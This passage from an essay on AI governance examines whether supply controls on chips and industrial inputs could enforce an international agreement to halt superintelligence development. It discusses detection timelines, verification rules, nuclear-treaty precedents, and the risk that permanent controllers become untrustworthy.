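Even after a country decides to build an automated industry, the first doubling takes several years in Binder's model. Large mines, power plants and factories are hard to hide from satellites, especially those that can detect heat. A country with a thousandth of the world's output would need ten doublings to match current world output. If the first took four years and the rest one year each, that would take 13 years.

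Other governments would have plenty of time to respond. They could stop selling the country machinery, impose sanctions or threaten to destroy its power plants, and at first it would be too weak to resist. Binder is probably right that someone would try, but a small country wouldn't necessarily succeed.

A great power would be much harder to stop. Nobody could safely bomb American or Chinese power plants, and sanctions would hurt a large industrial economy less. An agreement would therefore depend on both countries continuing to prefer restraint, each confident that it would notice early if the other changed its mind. The slow start helps too, because a government is more likely to hold back if it knows it would have years to catch the other cheating.

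The agreement would also need a rule that inspectors could check. A ban on machines that make more machines would cover every industrial economy. A limit on how quickly a country added power plants and machine tools would be easier to check, but it wouldn't prevent closure, because a country whose industry grew by only 3 per cent a year could still learn to make its own lithography machines. Chip controls would then no longer restrict it. Governments that wanted to keep those controls would have to limit growth and also inspect chip plants and toolmakers.

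### Buying time or enforcing restraint forever

A temporary control can give people time to build institutions that will later work without it. MIRI describes its agreement roughly this way, as "breathing room" for stronger international cooperation, more resilient infrastructure and research into safe AI.

A policy of restraint can rely on supply controls only if they last until the work they make time for is finished, and that work could be slow. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives examples from nuclear diplomacy. Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A treaty cutting American and Soviet arsenals took nine years to negotiate.

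If human engineers need more than a decade to replace the chip supply chain, governments might have just enough time to create an agency and a treaty. If automation cut that to three or four years, they probably wouldn't have enough time unless they had started well before the control came under pressure.

Governments could gain more time by dismantling AI chips and the plants that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. Their proposed agreement leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and they accept that a country that broke it might therefore move quickly.

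The time gained from supply controls is valuable only if governments use it to set up measures that will still work after the inputs stop being scarce. Inspectors who can enter a factory because its owner needs imported parts may lose access once the owner can make those parts. Governments would have to secure lasting inspection rights while they could still withhold the parts.

Using supply controls as the permanent means of enforcement is much more demanding. It would work only if no country outside the controllers' reach ever achieved closure and the controllers found every secret attempt before it became self-sufficient. They would also have to move to a new chokepoint, such as seeds, before each old one failed. For AI, they would have to hold back better algorithms for as long as the policy lasted. If the computation needed for a dangerous system fell by only 2 per cent a year, it would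 fall more than 400-fold in 300 years.

The controllers would also have to stay trustworthy. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would hold most of the power, which may be tolerable for a few decades if the alternative is a race to superintelligence. Over 10,000 years, both governments would almost certainly change beyond recognition, and whoever succeeded them could use the same controls to keep everyone else weak. Bostrom similarly worries that a world government might never allow the experiments that would show it was wrong. This is a particular problem for the long reflection, because its purpose is to let people change their minds.
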